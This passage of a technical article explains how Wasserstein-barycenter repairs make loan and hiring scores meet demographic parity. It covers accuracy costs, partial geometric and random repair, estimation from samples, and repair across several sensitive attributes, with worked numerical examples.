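For distributions of other shapes, the normal formula gives a lower bound on $W_2^2$. In the loan example, the groups have means of 0.62 and 0.38 and the same standard deviation, so the formula gives 0.0576, while $W_2^2$ is 0.06. The remaining 0.0024 comes from a difference in shape, because group A's distribution is the mirror image of group B's.

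Tierny and colleagues also divide the difference in means in a linear model into three parts, which come from the coefficient of the attribute itself, from features whose averages differ between groups, and from the interaction of the two. The interaction is negative when the attribute's coefficient partly offsets the effect of the features, and setting that coefficient to zero can then widen the gap between the groups' predictions.

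The means also give a lower bound on the extra squared error without requiring a model. The average of the best prediction in a group equals the average outcome there, so the extra error is at least $p_1 p_2$ times the squared difference between the groups' average outcomes. If 62% of group A and 38% of group B repay their bank loans, strong parity will add at least 0.0138 to the squared error.

One of the datasets that Chzhen and colleagues used allows a rough check. It covers 1,994 American communities, split into two nearly equal groups by the share of Black residents, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The minimum increase in squared error is therefore about $0.25 \times 0.22^2 = 0.012$. When they repaired the predictions of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, its squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.033. This increase of 0.013 is close to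 the minimum, although the repair did not remove all dependence on the group. Across the study's five datasets, repairing the random forest raised its squared error by 14% to 65%.

### A separate cut-off for each group

A bank that only makes yes-or-no decisions at one threshold needs only the same acceptance rate for every group, which it can reach by leaving the scores unchanged and using a different cut-off for each group. This looks like a much weaker requirement than identical score distributions, so meeting it might reduce accuracy less.

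Suppose again that the scores in the example are true probabilities, and count a decision as wrong if the bank lends to someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid. Without a parity requirement, the bank does best by lending to everyone with a score above 0.5, and 30% of its decisions are wrong. If the acceptance rate must be the same in every group, the bank should accept the applicants with the highest scores in each group, so it only has to choose the rate.

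| Accepted from both groups | Wrong decisions in group A | Wrong decisions in group B | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 38% | 52.4% |
| 20% | 46% | 30% | 39.6% |
| 40% | 34% | 30% | 32.4% |
| 60% | 30% | 34% | 31.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 46% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 38% | 62% | 47.6% |

The best common approval rate is 60%, at which 31.6% of the decisions are wrong. The bank can reach it with cut-offs of 0.58 for group A and 0.38 for group B. It would make the same decisions by repairing the scores and lending to everyone above 0.5.

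This agreement follows from a theorem in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023). If the best predictions in each group have a continuous distribution on an interval, then cutting the best independent predictor at 1/2 gives the most accurate decisions among those with equal acceptance rates.

Their proof first shows that the best rule uses one cut-off per group. Parity then requires every cut-off to lie at the same rank $\gamma$, so that the bank accepts the top $1 - \gamma$ of each group. Accepting a person whose probability of repaying is $r$, instead of refusing them, changes the expected number of wrong decisions by $(1 - r) - r = 1 - 2r$. If the bank refused everyone, the error rate would be $P(Y = 1)$. Accepting everyone above rank $\gamma$ changes it to

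$$P(Y = 1) + \int_\gamma^1 \sum_a p_a \big(1 - 2 Q_a(u)\big) \, du = P(Y = 1) + \int_\gamma^1 \big(1 - 2 Q^*(u)\big) \, du.$$

The integrand is negative wherever the barycenter's quantile function $Q^*$ exceeds 1/2. The best cut-off is therefore the rank $\gamma$ where $Q^*(\gamma) = 1/2$, so everyone whose repaired score is at least 1/2 is accepted. On the original scores, the cut-off for group $a$ is $Q_a(\gamma)$, and the weighted average of these cut-offs is 1/2. In an example from Gaucher and colleagues, the ordinary threshold accepts 70% of one group and 24% of the other. Raising the first group's cut-off to 0.8 and lowering the second's to 0.2 brings both rates to 47%.

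So strong demographic parity reduces accuracy no more than parity at a single threshold does. The same holds if the two kinds of error have different costs. If a bad loan costs $y$ and a refused good borrower costs $1 - y$, the best rule with equal acceptance rates accepts applicants whose repaired score is above $y$. A bank whose costs change can keep the same repaired scores and move the threshold. For the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ignores correct refusals, Gaucher and colleagues derive an equation for the threshold. In the example, the solution is about 0.36, and the bank accepts 80% of each group.

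The $W_1$ barycenter changes the fewest decisions, but cutting it at the usual threshold does not always give the most accurate ones. Suppose that a bad loan costs 0.55 and a refused good borrower costs 0.45, so the usual threshold is 0.55. The $W_1$ barycenter gives the middle fifth of both groups a repaired score of 0.6, so the bank accepts them. We expect 9.6 of these 20 people to default, so lending to them costs 5.28, while refusing them would cost only 4.68. The $W_2$ barycenter gives them 0.52, so the bank refuses them. Both repairs rank people in the same way, so the bank could also correct the $W_1$ decisions by raising its threshold, but the $W_2$ barycenter does not need this adjustment.

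The number of extra wrong decisions has its own formula. For someone with a score of $\eta$, the best decision is wrong with probability $1/2 - |\eta - 1/2|$. Writing $g^*$ for the repaired score, Gaucher and colleagues show that parity raises the error rate by

$$E\,|\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}| - E\,|g^* - \tfrac{1}{2}|.$$

In the example, the loss in accuracy is $0.2 - 0.184 = 0.016$. All of it comes from the middle fifth, the only rank at which the two groups' scores lie on opposite sides of 1/2. For every 100 applicants, the bank now lends to eight people in group B whose chance of repaying is 40%. Each of these decisions has a 60% chance of being wrong instead of 40%, which adds 1.6 wrong decisions.

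The repair can therefore raise the squared error without causing more wrong decisions. If one group's scores lie around 0.6 and the other's around 0.8, the repair changes everyone's score but no decision at a threshold of 1/2. The square root of the barycenter cost is an upper bound on the increase in the error rate, but a loose one. In the earlier example it is 0.12, more than seven times the actual increase.

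### Biased labels and poor models

All these results measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. In lending, the record shows whether a borrower repaid, but elsewhere it often contains someone's judgement. Chzhen and colleagues note that the market salaries predicted in their example might be discriminatory, and Divol and Gaucher give the example of a recruiter's opinion of whether a candidate is qualified.

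Suppose that the 100 applicants are job candidates and that their scores correctly predict a recruiter's verdict. Suppose also that the recruiter underrates group B, whose members are in fact as likely to be qualified as the members of group A at the same rank. An employer who cuts the scores at 0.5 gets the following error rates:

| | Wrong according to the recruiter's verdicts | Wrong according to actual qualifications |
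|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 30% | 36.4% |
| After the repair | 31.6% | 30% |

The repair makes decisions slightly less accurate when they are judged against the recruiter's recorded verdicts, but it removes about a sixth of the errors when they are judged against actual qualifications. If the recruiter's verdicts were correct, the records would look exactly the same and the loss of accuracy would be real. No test on the recorded verdicts can show whether they were correct, so the employer needs other evidence, such as how the people it hired performed.

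Even when the bias is real, a repair corrects only part of it. It shifts and stretches a whole group's scores but keeps everyone's rank within the group. If the recruiter also marks down women who have taken a career break, they stay as far down the women's ranking as before.

The other assumption is that the model being repaired makes the best possible predictions. Only accuracy, not parity, depends on this. Suppose a model gives group B the same set of scores as before but assigns them at random. The repaired scores still satisfy parity exactly, and the bank still accepts 60% of each group. But it now accepts a random 60% of group B, so its error rate there is 52.4% instead of 34%. An audit that only compared the groups' score distributions would not detect the increase in errors.

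However, a small error in the model causes only a limited loss of accuracy after repair. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) extend the theory of error rates to several classes and bound how far a repaired classifier's error rate can exceed the lowest rate possible under parity. The bound depends on the average absolute difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Fukuchi (2025) studies regression in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, and shows that under certain conditions on the data, repairing the best ordinary method gives one that achieves parity in the limit and whose worst-case error shrinks as fast as possible for such methods as data increases. Developers can then concentrate on improving the ordinary model and repair it afterwards.

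With an imperfect model, the change in error from a repair is a poor guide to quality. The cross term in the first step of the proof no longer has to be zero, so the squared error can rise by less than the average squared movement of the scores, or even fall. In the crime data, repairing a linear model raised its squared error by 0.008, compared with 0.013 for the random forest. But the linear model's error rose from 0.033 to 0.041, while the repaired random forest was as accurate as the unrepaired linear model.

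## Partial repair

A total repair can reduce accuracy more than a decision-maker will accept. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, consider exact parity too rigid for many uses because of this loss. Legal standards can also be looser than full independence. The four-fifths rule, for example, accepts a ratio of 0.8 between acceptance rates. An employer who suspects that biased verdicts explain only part of the gap between two groups also has a reason to remove only that part.

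Two simple methods repair the scores only partially. In both, a number $\lambda$ between 0 (no repair) and 1 (total repair) sets how much.

### Two ways to go halfway

Geometric repair, which *Certifying and removing disparate impact* introduced, moves every score a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its fully repaired value. If $g(r, a)$ is the fully repaired score, the new score is

$$g_\lambda(r, a) = (1 - \lambda)\, r + \lambda\, g(r, a).$$

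Random repair, which del Barrio and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives each person the fully repaired score $g(r, a)$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves the original score $r$ unchanged.

The table applies geometric repair with $\lambda = 0.5$ to the five ranks of the loan example.

| Rank within the group | Group A, before | Group B, before | Total repair | Group A, half repair | Group B, half repair |
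|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Second fifth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Middle fifth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Highest fifth | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

With random repair, nobody gets the scores in the last two columns. A member of group B in the middle fifth, for example, gets either 0.4 or 0.52, each with probability 1/2.

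Both methods halve the average gap in acceptance rates, from 24 points to 12. Geometric repair multiplies the gap between the two groups' quantile functions by $1 - \lambda$ at every rank. Random repair multiplies the gap between their cumulative curves by $1 - \lambda$ at every threshold, because a fraction $\lambda$ of each group now follows the same distribution. Both methods therefore shrink the area between the curves, which is the distance $W_1$, by the same factor.

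At a single threshold the results can differ. With a threshold of 0.45, the original gap is 40 points. Geometric repair closes it completely, while random repair reduces it to 20 points on average. With a threshold of 0.65, the original gap is 20 points, and geometric repair leaves it unchanged while random repair halves it.

At a threshold of 0.5, both methods reduce the gap from 40 points to 20 by giving eight more loans to group B. Geometric repair gives them to the eight people whose original score was 0.5, while random repair gives them, on average, to four of these eight and to four of the eight people with a score of 0.4. If the scores are true probabilities, geometric repair adds no wrong decisions here, because lending to someone with even odds of repaying is as likely to be wrong as refusing. Random repair adds 0.8 wrong decisions per 100 applicants, half of the 1.6 that total repair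 adds. More generally, del Barrio and colleagues show that the error rate after random repair is $1 - \lambda$ times the original error rate plus $\lambda$ times the error rate after total repair.

Geometric repair also has a lower squared error than random repair. It moves everyone a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance, so the mean squared movement is $\lambda^2$ times that of a total repair. Random repair moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the people the whole distance, so its mean squared movement is $\lambda$ times that of a total repair. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mean squared movement is 0.0036 for geometric repair and 0.0072 for random repair.

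A bank that wants a ratio of 0.8 between the acceptance rates at the threshold of 0.5 needs $\lambda = 0.7$ with random repair. With geometric repair, the ratio stays at 0.67 until $\lambda$ passes 0.83, when the middle fifth of group B crosses the threshold and the ratio jumps to 1. The mean squared movement is about 0.010 in both cases, but geometric repair gives the bank full parity at that threshold instead of a ratio of 0.8.

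### Groups that stay recognisable

The argument for random repair is that it better hides which group a person belongs to. The relevant measure is total variation distance, which determines how well someone could guess the group from the score.

Del Barrio and colleagues give a counterexample to geometric repair. Take two equally large groups, one with values spread uniformly between $K$ and $K + 1$ and the other between $-K - 1$ and $-K$. Their barycenter is uniform between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Each interval has length 1, and one is a copy of the other, shifted by $2K + 1$. Geometric repair reduces the shift to $(1 - \lambda)(2K + 1)$ but does not change the lengths, so the total variation distance is

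$$d_{TV} = \min\big(1, \ (1 - \lambda)(2K + 1)\big).$$

It stays at 1 until the intervals start to overlap, which happens when $\lambda$ exceeds $2K/(2K + 1)$. For $K = 10$, anyone who sees a value can still name the group with certainty after a 95% repair.

The same thing happens to the narrow groups with scores from 0.40 to 0.42 and from 0.60 to 0.62. If the groups are equally large, a 90% repair moves them to 0.49–0.51 and 0.51–0.53, and a threshold of 0.51 still accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. In the loan example, a half repair even makes the groups easier to tell apart. A fifth of each group has a score of 0.5 before the repair, so the total variation distance between the groups is 0.8. After the repair, they have no score in common and the distance is 1.

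Random repair avoids this problem. With probability $\lambda$, a person's score comes from the common distribution whatever the group, so del Barrio and colleagues obtain the bound

$$d_{TV} \le 1 - \lambda.$$

The exact distance after repair is $1 - \lambda$ times the original distance, because the part the two distributions share cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the loan example, a half repair lowers the distance from 0.8 to 0.4. The bound means that someone who guesses the group from the score after a half repair will be wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two groups.

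In the two narrow groups, that average combines two outcomes, because a half repair makes half of the people impossible to tell apart and leaves the other half as recognisable as before.

Random repair can lead the bank to treat similar people differently by chance. Suppose two members of group B submit identical applications and both score 0.4. One may receive a repaired score of 0.52 and get a loan, while the other keeps 0.4 and is refused. Someone with a score of 0.5 may also lose out to someone in the same group with 0.4. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Geometric repair gives both applicants 0.46 and never reverses the order within a group. Random repair also needs a safeguard against repeated attempts, since a refused applicant could otherwise reapply until approved.

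Del Barrio and colleagues compared the two methods on the task of predicting from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They repaired input features such as age and working hours, not scores. With logistic regression, random repair needed $\lambda = 0.3$ to meet their standard of 0.8 for the disparate impact ratio between women and men, and had an error rate of 20.7%. Geometric repair needed $\lambda = 0.55$ and had an error rate of 21.4%. With a random forest, both methods needed $\lambda = 0.5$, and the error rates were 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair. Random repair was more accurate in both cases, contrary to what the loan example suggests, possibly because both classifiers were trained on unrepaired data and random repair leaves some people's features unchanged.

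### The exact trade-off for squared error

For squared error, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, worked out the lowest possible cost of any partial repair. They define the unfairness of a predictor $f$ as

$$U(f) = \min_\nu \sum_a p_a W_2^2(\nu_a, \nu),$$

where $\nu_a$ is the distribution of its predictions in group $a$. This is the transport cost from the previous section, applied to any predictor and not only to the best prediction $\eta$. Because the distances are squared, halving all the gaps between the groups reduces the unfairness to a quarter.

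Suppose that a predictor may keep at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the unfairness of $\eta$. If no single prediction has positive mass in any group, the least extra squared error is

$$(1 - \sqrt{\alpha})^2 \, U(\eta),$$

and geometric repair of $\eta$ with $\lambda = 1 - \sqrt{\alpha}$ attains it. Since $U(\eta)$ is the cost of a total repair, the factor $(1 - \sqrt{\alpha})^2$ is the share of that cost that the partial repair incurs.

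Geometric repair attains this value. It multiplies all distances to the barycenter by $1 - \lambda = \sqrt{\alpha}$, which multiplies the unfairness by $\alpha$, and its mean squared movement is $\lambda^2$ times that of a total repair.

To show that no predictor does better, take any $f$ that meets the limit, and let $\nu$ be the barycenter of its group distributions $\nu_a$. The triangle inequality gives

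$$\sqrt{U(\eta)} \le \sqrt{\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu)} \le \sqrt{\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu_a)} + \sqrt{\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\nu_a, \nu)}.$$

The first inequality holds because $U(\eta)$ is the least cost of moving the groups' best predictions to any common distribution. The last term is $\sqrt{U(f)}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\alpha\, U(\eta)}$, so the term before it is at least $(1 - \sqrt{\alpha})\sqrt{U(\eta)}$. The square of that earlier term is a lower bound on the extra squared error of $f$ because, as in the proof for total repair, $f$ defines a transport plan from $\mu_a$ to $\nu_a$.

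| Repair $\lambda$ | Gaps that remain | Unfairness that remains | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.29 | 71% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 6% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Halving the unfairness thus increases the squared error by only about 9% as much as a total repair does. In the loan example, the error would rise by 0.0012 instead of 0.0144. But because unfairness is a squared quantity, the average gap in acceptance rates would fall only from 24 points to 17. Halving that gap would add a quarter of the full increase in error. The first tenth of the repair adds 1% of the full increase and the last tenth adds 19%, so choosing $\lambda$ to stop slightly short of parity preserves a good deal of accuracy.

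In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer (2022) measure disparity by the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of groups and find that the same paths to the barycenter are optimal. They also use this result to design a method for repairing the input data.

Low unfairness does not ensure a small gap at every threshold. Chzhen and Schreuder bound the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances between each group and the whole population by a constant times the fourth root of the unfairness. Halving the unfairness lowers its fourth root by only 16%, and the constant grows with the height of the density. For the two narrow groups, the bound exceeds the largest possible distance, so it is useless.

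The trade-off becomes linear when it is measured without squared distances. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues measure how much a repair changes the scores by their average absolute movement, and the disparity by the average gap in acceptance rates. By these measures, geometric repair moves the scores a fraction $\lambda$ as far as full repair does and removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap, so halving the gap takes half as much movement as closing it. Random repair has the same trade-off.

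Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also state that no other rule improves on geometric repair towards the $W_2$ barycenter by these measures, but with two groups this is true only if the groups are the same size. In the loan example, partial repair towards the $W_1$ barycenter closes the same share of the gap with 17% less movement.

### Moving everyone or merging some

Instead of fixing $\lambda$, a developer can put a price on unfairness and look for the predictor with the lowest total of error and penalty:

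$$\min_f \ E(f - \eta)^2 + \kappa \, D(\nu_1, \nu_2).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two groups' predictions and $\kappa$ is the penalty's weight. Generali Lince and colleagues solved this problem for two choices of $D$, the squared distance $W_2^2$ and total variation. Their theory also covers rules that do not take the sensitive attribute as an input, but the formulas are simplest for attribute-aware rules.

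With the $W_2^2$ penalty, the solution is geometric repair. Consider two people of equal rank whose scores differ by $d$. Moving both a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to their common value adds $p_1 p_2 \lambda^2 d^2$ to the error and leaves a penalty of $\kappa (1 - \lambda)^2 d^2$. The sum is smallest at

$$\lambda = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + p_1 p_2}.$$

The best fraction does not depend on the gap $d$, so it is the same for every pair. In the loan example, $p_1 p_2 = 0.24$, so a weight of 0.24 gives a half repair.

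With total variation, moving two scores closer together does not lower the penalty unless they become equal. A pair therefore either merges completely or does not move. Merging a score $x_1$ from group 1 with a score $x_2$ from group 2 adds $p_1 p_2 (x_1 - x_2)^2$ to the error, and leaving them apart costs $\kappa$. Hence

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) = p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 \quad \text{if } p_1 p_2 (x_1 - x_2)^2 \le \kappa,$$

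and otherwise both people keep their original scores. The best pairing minimises the average of $\min\big(\kappa, \ p_1 p_2 (x_1 - x_2)^2\big)$. It need not match people by rank, because once a pair is too far apart to merge, a larger distance costs nothing more.

The loan example shows how much this can matter. Suppose $\kappa = 0.0054$, so that pairs merge if their scores differ by at most 0.15. People of equal rank differ by 0.2 or 0.3, so matching by rank would merge nobody. The best pairing is shifted by one rank:

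| Group A | Group B | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth, 0.3 | Second fifth, 0.2 | 0.26 for both |
| Second fifth, 0.5 | Middle fifth, 0.4 | 0.46 for both |
| Middle fifth, 0.6 | Fourth fifth, 0.5 | 0.56 for both |
| Fourth fifth, 0.8 | Highest fifth, 0.7 | 0.76 for both |
| Highest fifth, 0.9 | Lowest fifth, 0.1 | No change: 0.9 and 0.1 |

The total variation distance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the mean squared movement is 0.0019, or 13% of the movement in a total repair. Random repair would need $\lambda = 0.75$ to reach the same distance, with more than five times the squared movement, because the lottery also moves people whose counterparts are far away. But the average gap in acceptance rates is still 16 points. Geometric repair with the same mean squared movement would reduce it to about 15, although no score would occur in both groups.

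As $\kappa$ increases, more pairs merge, and beyond a certain weight all of them do. The pairing is then by rank again, and the repair is total. The $W_2^2$ penalty, by contrast, approaches total repair gradually and never reaches it at any finite weight.

Generali Lince and colleagues connect the two penalties with positions in moral philosophy. They call the $W_2^2$ penalty egalitarian because everyone shares the burden of reducing the inequality. They call the total variation penalty sufficientarian because it secures equality for as many people as possible while keeping the burden acceptable, and tolerates inequality at the extremes.

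The sufficientarian label fits less well. Sufficientarians care about whether everyone has enough, so they would direct help to the people with the lowest scores. Under the total variation penalty, whether someone's score changes depends on how close a suitable partner is, not on how low the score is. In the example, the eight people at the bottom of group B gain nothing, while everyone else in the group gains 0.06. A bank that adopted this penalty would have to explain to those eight people that it left their scores alone because equal treatment required too large a change.

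### Error rates at every threshold

Partial repair can also be the better choice when the aim is equal error rates, because equalizing acceptance rates can overshoot that aim. If the original scores are true probabilities, as before, then 74% of good borrowers in group A and 37% in group B get a loan at a threshold of 0.5 before the repair. Total repair leaves group A's share at 74% but raises group B's to 84%, so the gap now favors group B. Random repair with $\lambda$ of about 0.79 would close the gap on average.

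Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues look for the best $\lambda$ across all thresholds, using geometric repair. Let $\gamma_a(\tau)$ be the acceptance rate at threshold $\tau$ among some part of group $a$, such as the people who would repay or those who would default. Their measure of disparity is the average gap

$$U_\gamma = \int_0^1 |\gamma_0(\tau) - \gamma_1(\tau)| \, d\tau.$$

If $\gamma_a$ covers the whole group, this is the $W_1$ distance between the groups' scores. $U_\gamma$ is provably convex in $\lambda$, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum.

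Quantile functions give a short proof that $U_\gamma$ is convex in $\lambda$. For people who would repay, $U_\gamma$ is the $W_1$ distance between the two groups' scores, which is the average absolute gap between their quantile functions. Geometric repair preserves the order within each group, so each quantile function changes linearly with $\lambda$. The absolute gap at each quantile is therefore convex in $\lambda$, and so is the average. The disparity at the best $\lambda$ may still be large, and finding that $\lambda$ requires data with recorded outcomes, which an ordinary repair does not need.

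In the experiments on US income data, the remaining disparity was small. For a logistic regression with race as the sensitive attribute, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.73 for equal acceptance of people with high incomes and about 0.75 for a measure that combines both kinds of error.

| Acceptance of people with high incomes | Average gap | Largest gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 21.9 points | 43.0 points | 0.834 |
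| Best geometric repair | 2.5 points | 6.8 points | 0.816 |
| Total repair by the method of Jiang and colleagues | 2.8 points | 12.9 points | 0.800 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with a high income above a randomly chosen person without one. The average gap is almost the same for partial and total repair, so the advantage of partial repair is mainly in the largest gap and in accuracy.

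In a second test, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a different type of classifier, total repair raised the combined disparity in error rates from 0.035 to 0.047. The best partial repair lowered it to 0.032, a change well within the variation between trials. The unrepaired model already had nearly equal error rates, so there was little for any repair to improve.

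## Estimating the repair from data

The repair rule $g(r, a) = Q^*(F_a(r))$ requires the exact distribution of scores in every group, but a bank has only a sample of applicants. Chzhen and colleagues replace each unknown function in the rule with its counterpart computed from the sample, a method called plug-in estimation. The sample must include each person's features and group, but it doesn't need to include whether they repaid, so the bank can use everyone who has applied, including people it refused.

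### From a sample to a repaired score

The bank prepares the repair once:

1. It splits the sample by group and divides each group at random into two halves.
2. It runs the trained model on everyone and adds a tiny random number to each score, drawn uniformly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a $\sigma$ of about 0.00001.
3. It sorts the scores in each half.

The bank uses one half of each group's scores to find ranks and the other half to find quantiles. When someone from group $a$ applies, the bank adds a random number to their score and finds where the result falls in the rank half of group $a$. If it exceeds 35 of the 50 scores there, the applicant's rank is 0.7. The bank then takes the score at rank 0.7 from the quantile half of every group and averages these scores, weighting each by its group's share.

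The bank sorts the $N$ scores only once, which takes on the order of $N \log N$ steps. Each applicant then needs one binary search, which halves the list at every step, so searching a million scores takes about 20 comparisons.

Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025) present *EquiPy*, a Python package that implements this method. They advise against fitting the repair on the model's training data. Models usually fit their training cases more closely than new ones, so the scores for the two can have different distributions.

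### Why the scores need noise

A decision tree sorts applicants into a limited number of classes and gives everyone in a class the same score. Such ties invalidate the proof of independence, which needs ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In the example of the two districts, southerners score 0.4 and northerners 0.7, and southerners make up 70% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Without noise, every southerner has a rank of 0.7 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. If the groups are equally large, the repair raises the score of southerners in group 0 to 0.55 and leaves all other scores unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank still accepts 30% of group 0 and 80% of group 1. At 0.5, it accepts all of group 0 and 80% of group 1.

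The noise breaks the ties at random. The southerners of group 0 now have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 0.7, and the northerners of group 1 have ranks from 0.2 to 1. After the repair, 20% of each group score about 0.4, 50% score about 0.55 and 30% score about 0.7. The noise thus implements the lottery that Le Gouic and colleagues described. As with random repair, the bank should store each applicant's random number so that applicants don't get a new draw by reapplying.

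### How close the result is to parity

Let $N_a$ be the number of people from group $a$ in the sample. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, for any model and any population, the estimated repair $\hat g$ satisfies

$$E \sup_t \big| P(\hat g \le t \mid a, \text{sample}) - P(\hat g \le t \mid b, \text{sample}) \big| \le \frac{6}{\sqrt{\min(N_a, N_b) + 1}}.$$

The left side is the largest gap in acceptance rates that future applicants will face at any threshold, averaged over the samples the bank might have drawn.

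The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, by which the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of $n$ observations and the true one is at most $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$ on average. The rank half of group $a$ has $n = N_a/2$ observations, so its average error is at most $\sqrt{\pi/N_a}$. The share of future applicants with an estimated rank of at most $u$ differs from $u$ by no more than this error. Adding the errors of two groups with at least $N$ people each gives $2\sqrt{\pi/N}$, or about $3.5/\sqrt{N}$. The published proof unnecessarily doubles each error, which would give a constant of 7.1, but the stated bound is correct by the argument above.

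The bound is loose. For two groups with samples of equal size $N$, large-sample theory gives an expected gap of about $1.74/\sqrt{N}$.

| People from each group | Published bound | Direct argument | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

With 100 people per group, the bound allows a gap of 60 percentage points, and the expected gap is 17 points. A bank needs about 1,200 people from each group to reduce the expected gap to five points, and 14,400 from each to reduce the published bound to five points.

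Chzhen and colleagues also prove a bound of $2/(\min(N_a, N_b) + 2)$, which is only about two percentage points when the smaller group has 100 people. This bound averages over samples before comparing the groups, so a sample that favours group A cancels one that favours group B. A bank that fits its repair on a single sample does not get this cancellation.

The accuracy of the repaired scores also depends on the model. If the density of the scores in each group is bounded above and below by positive constants, the average error of the estimated repair is of the same order as the largest of the errors in the model, the groups' distributions and the groups' shares. Unlabelled data are usually plentiful, so the model's error tends to be the largest. For partial repair, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* also proves convergence rates for the estimated quantile functions.

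In Fukuchi's error bound, the sample size that matters for the transport maps is the smallest value of $N_a/p_a$. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants but only 200 of the 10,000 people in a sample. The bound is the same as for a representative sample of 2,000.

### Small groups and many attributes

The highest and lowest ranks are the hardest to estimate. If the half of a group's sample used to estimate ranks has 50 people, every later applicant who scores above all 50 gets the same top rank. On average this affects 2% of the group, but in one sample in 20 it affects more than 5.8%. If a scholarship goes to the top few percent, the repair can no longer distinguish between the strongest candidates.

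Groups shrink quickly when a bank wants scores to be independent of several attributes at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersections, such as older white women without disabilities. A sample of 10,000 has an average of about ten people in each, and the published bound on the gap is then 1.8, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that fairness estimates for small subgroups can vary greatly even when the whole dataset is large. For the same reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects treating every intersection as a separate group.

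*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) offers a compromise that requires parity for each single attribute but only for the larger intersections. This makes estimation possible but does not protect people in the smallest intersections as a group.

### One attribute after another

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, try to avoid small groups by repairing the attributes in turn. For example, a repair might first match the ranks of men and women, then use the repaired scores to match those of white and non-white people. Each step uses only the groups of one attribute, and a decision-maker can choose a different degree of repair for each. Hu and colleagues state that the final scores don't depend on the order of the steps and are the same as those from a repair across all intersections. Fernandes Machado and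 colleagues repeat both claims.

Neither claim holds in general if the steps use single-attribute groups. A counterexample has four equally large intersections whose scores lie in equally narrow bands around the values in the table.

| | Before | Sex first, then race | Race first, then sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| White women | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Non-white men | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
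| Non-white women | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

When the repair starts with race, it matches white men with non-white women, because they are the higher-scoring halves of their racial groups. Both move to 0.7, while white women and non-white men move to 0.5. Men and women now have the same distribution, so the second step, repairing by sex, changes nothing. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank would accept all white men and non-white women and reject everyone else, even though it would accept half of each sex and half of each racial group. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

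The proof by Hu and colleagues uses the fact that, on a line, the barycenter of several barycenters is the barycenter of all the original distributions. This applies if the first step repairs sex separately within each race. The order of the repairs then makes no difference, but the first step requires the distribution for every combination of sex and race, so small samples are again a problem.

If the attributes are correlated, the second step can also undo part of the first. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 80% of men and 20% of women are white, and white people score 0.7 and others 0.5. Men then average 0.66 and women 0.54. Repairing for sex brings both averages to 0.60, but repairing for race afterwards moves the men's average to 0.58 and the women's to 0.62.

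Hu and colleagues measure unfairness by adding the distances for the individual attributes, but this sum cannot detect gerrymandering. Even by this measure, the total was 1.05 after the repair on a dataset with ten attributes and 4,464 cases. An auditor should check the larger intersections directly.

### Testing the remaining distance

Two samples will almost always differ a little, even if they come from the same distribution. An auditor who finds a positive Wasserstein distance after a repair therefore needs to know how much of it is due to chance.

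del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, show that the estimated squared distance $\hat W_2^2$ between samples of $n$ and $m$ scores is approximately normal when the samples are large. This gives the 95% confidence interval

$$\hat W_2^2 \pm 1.96 \, \hat\sigma \sqrt{\frac{n + m}{nm}},$$

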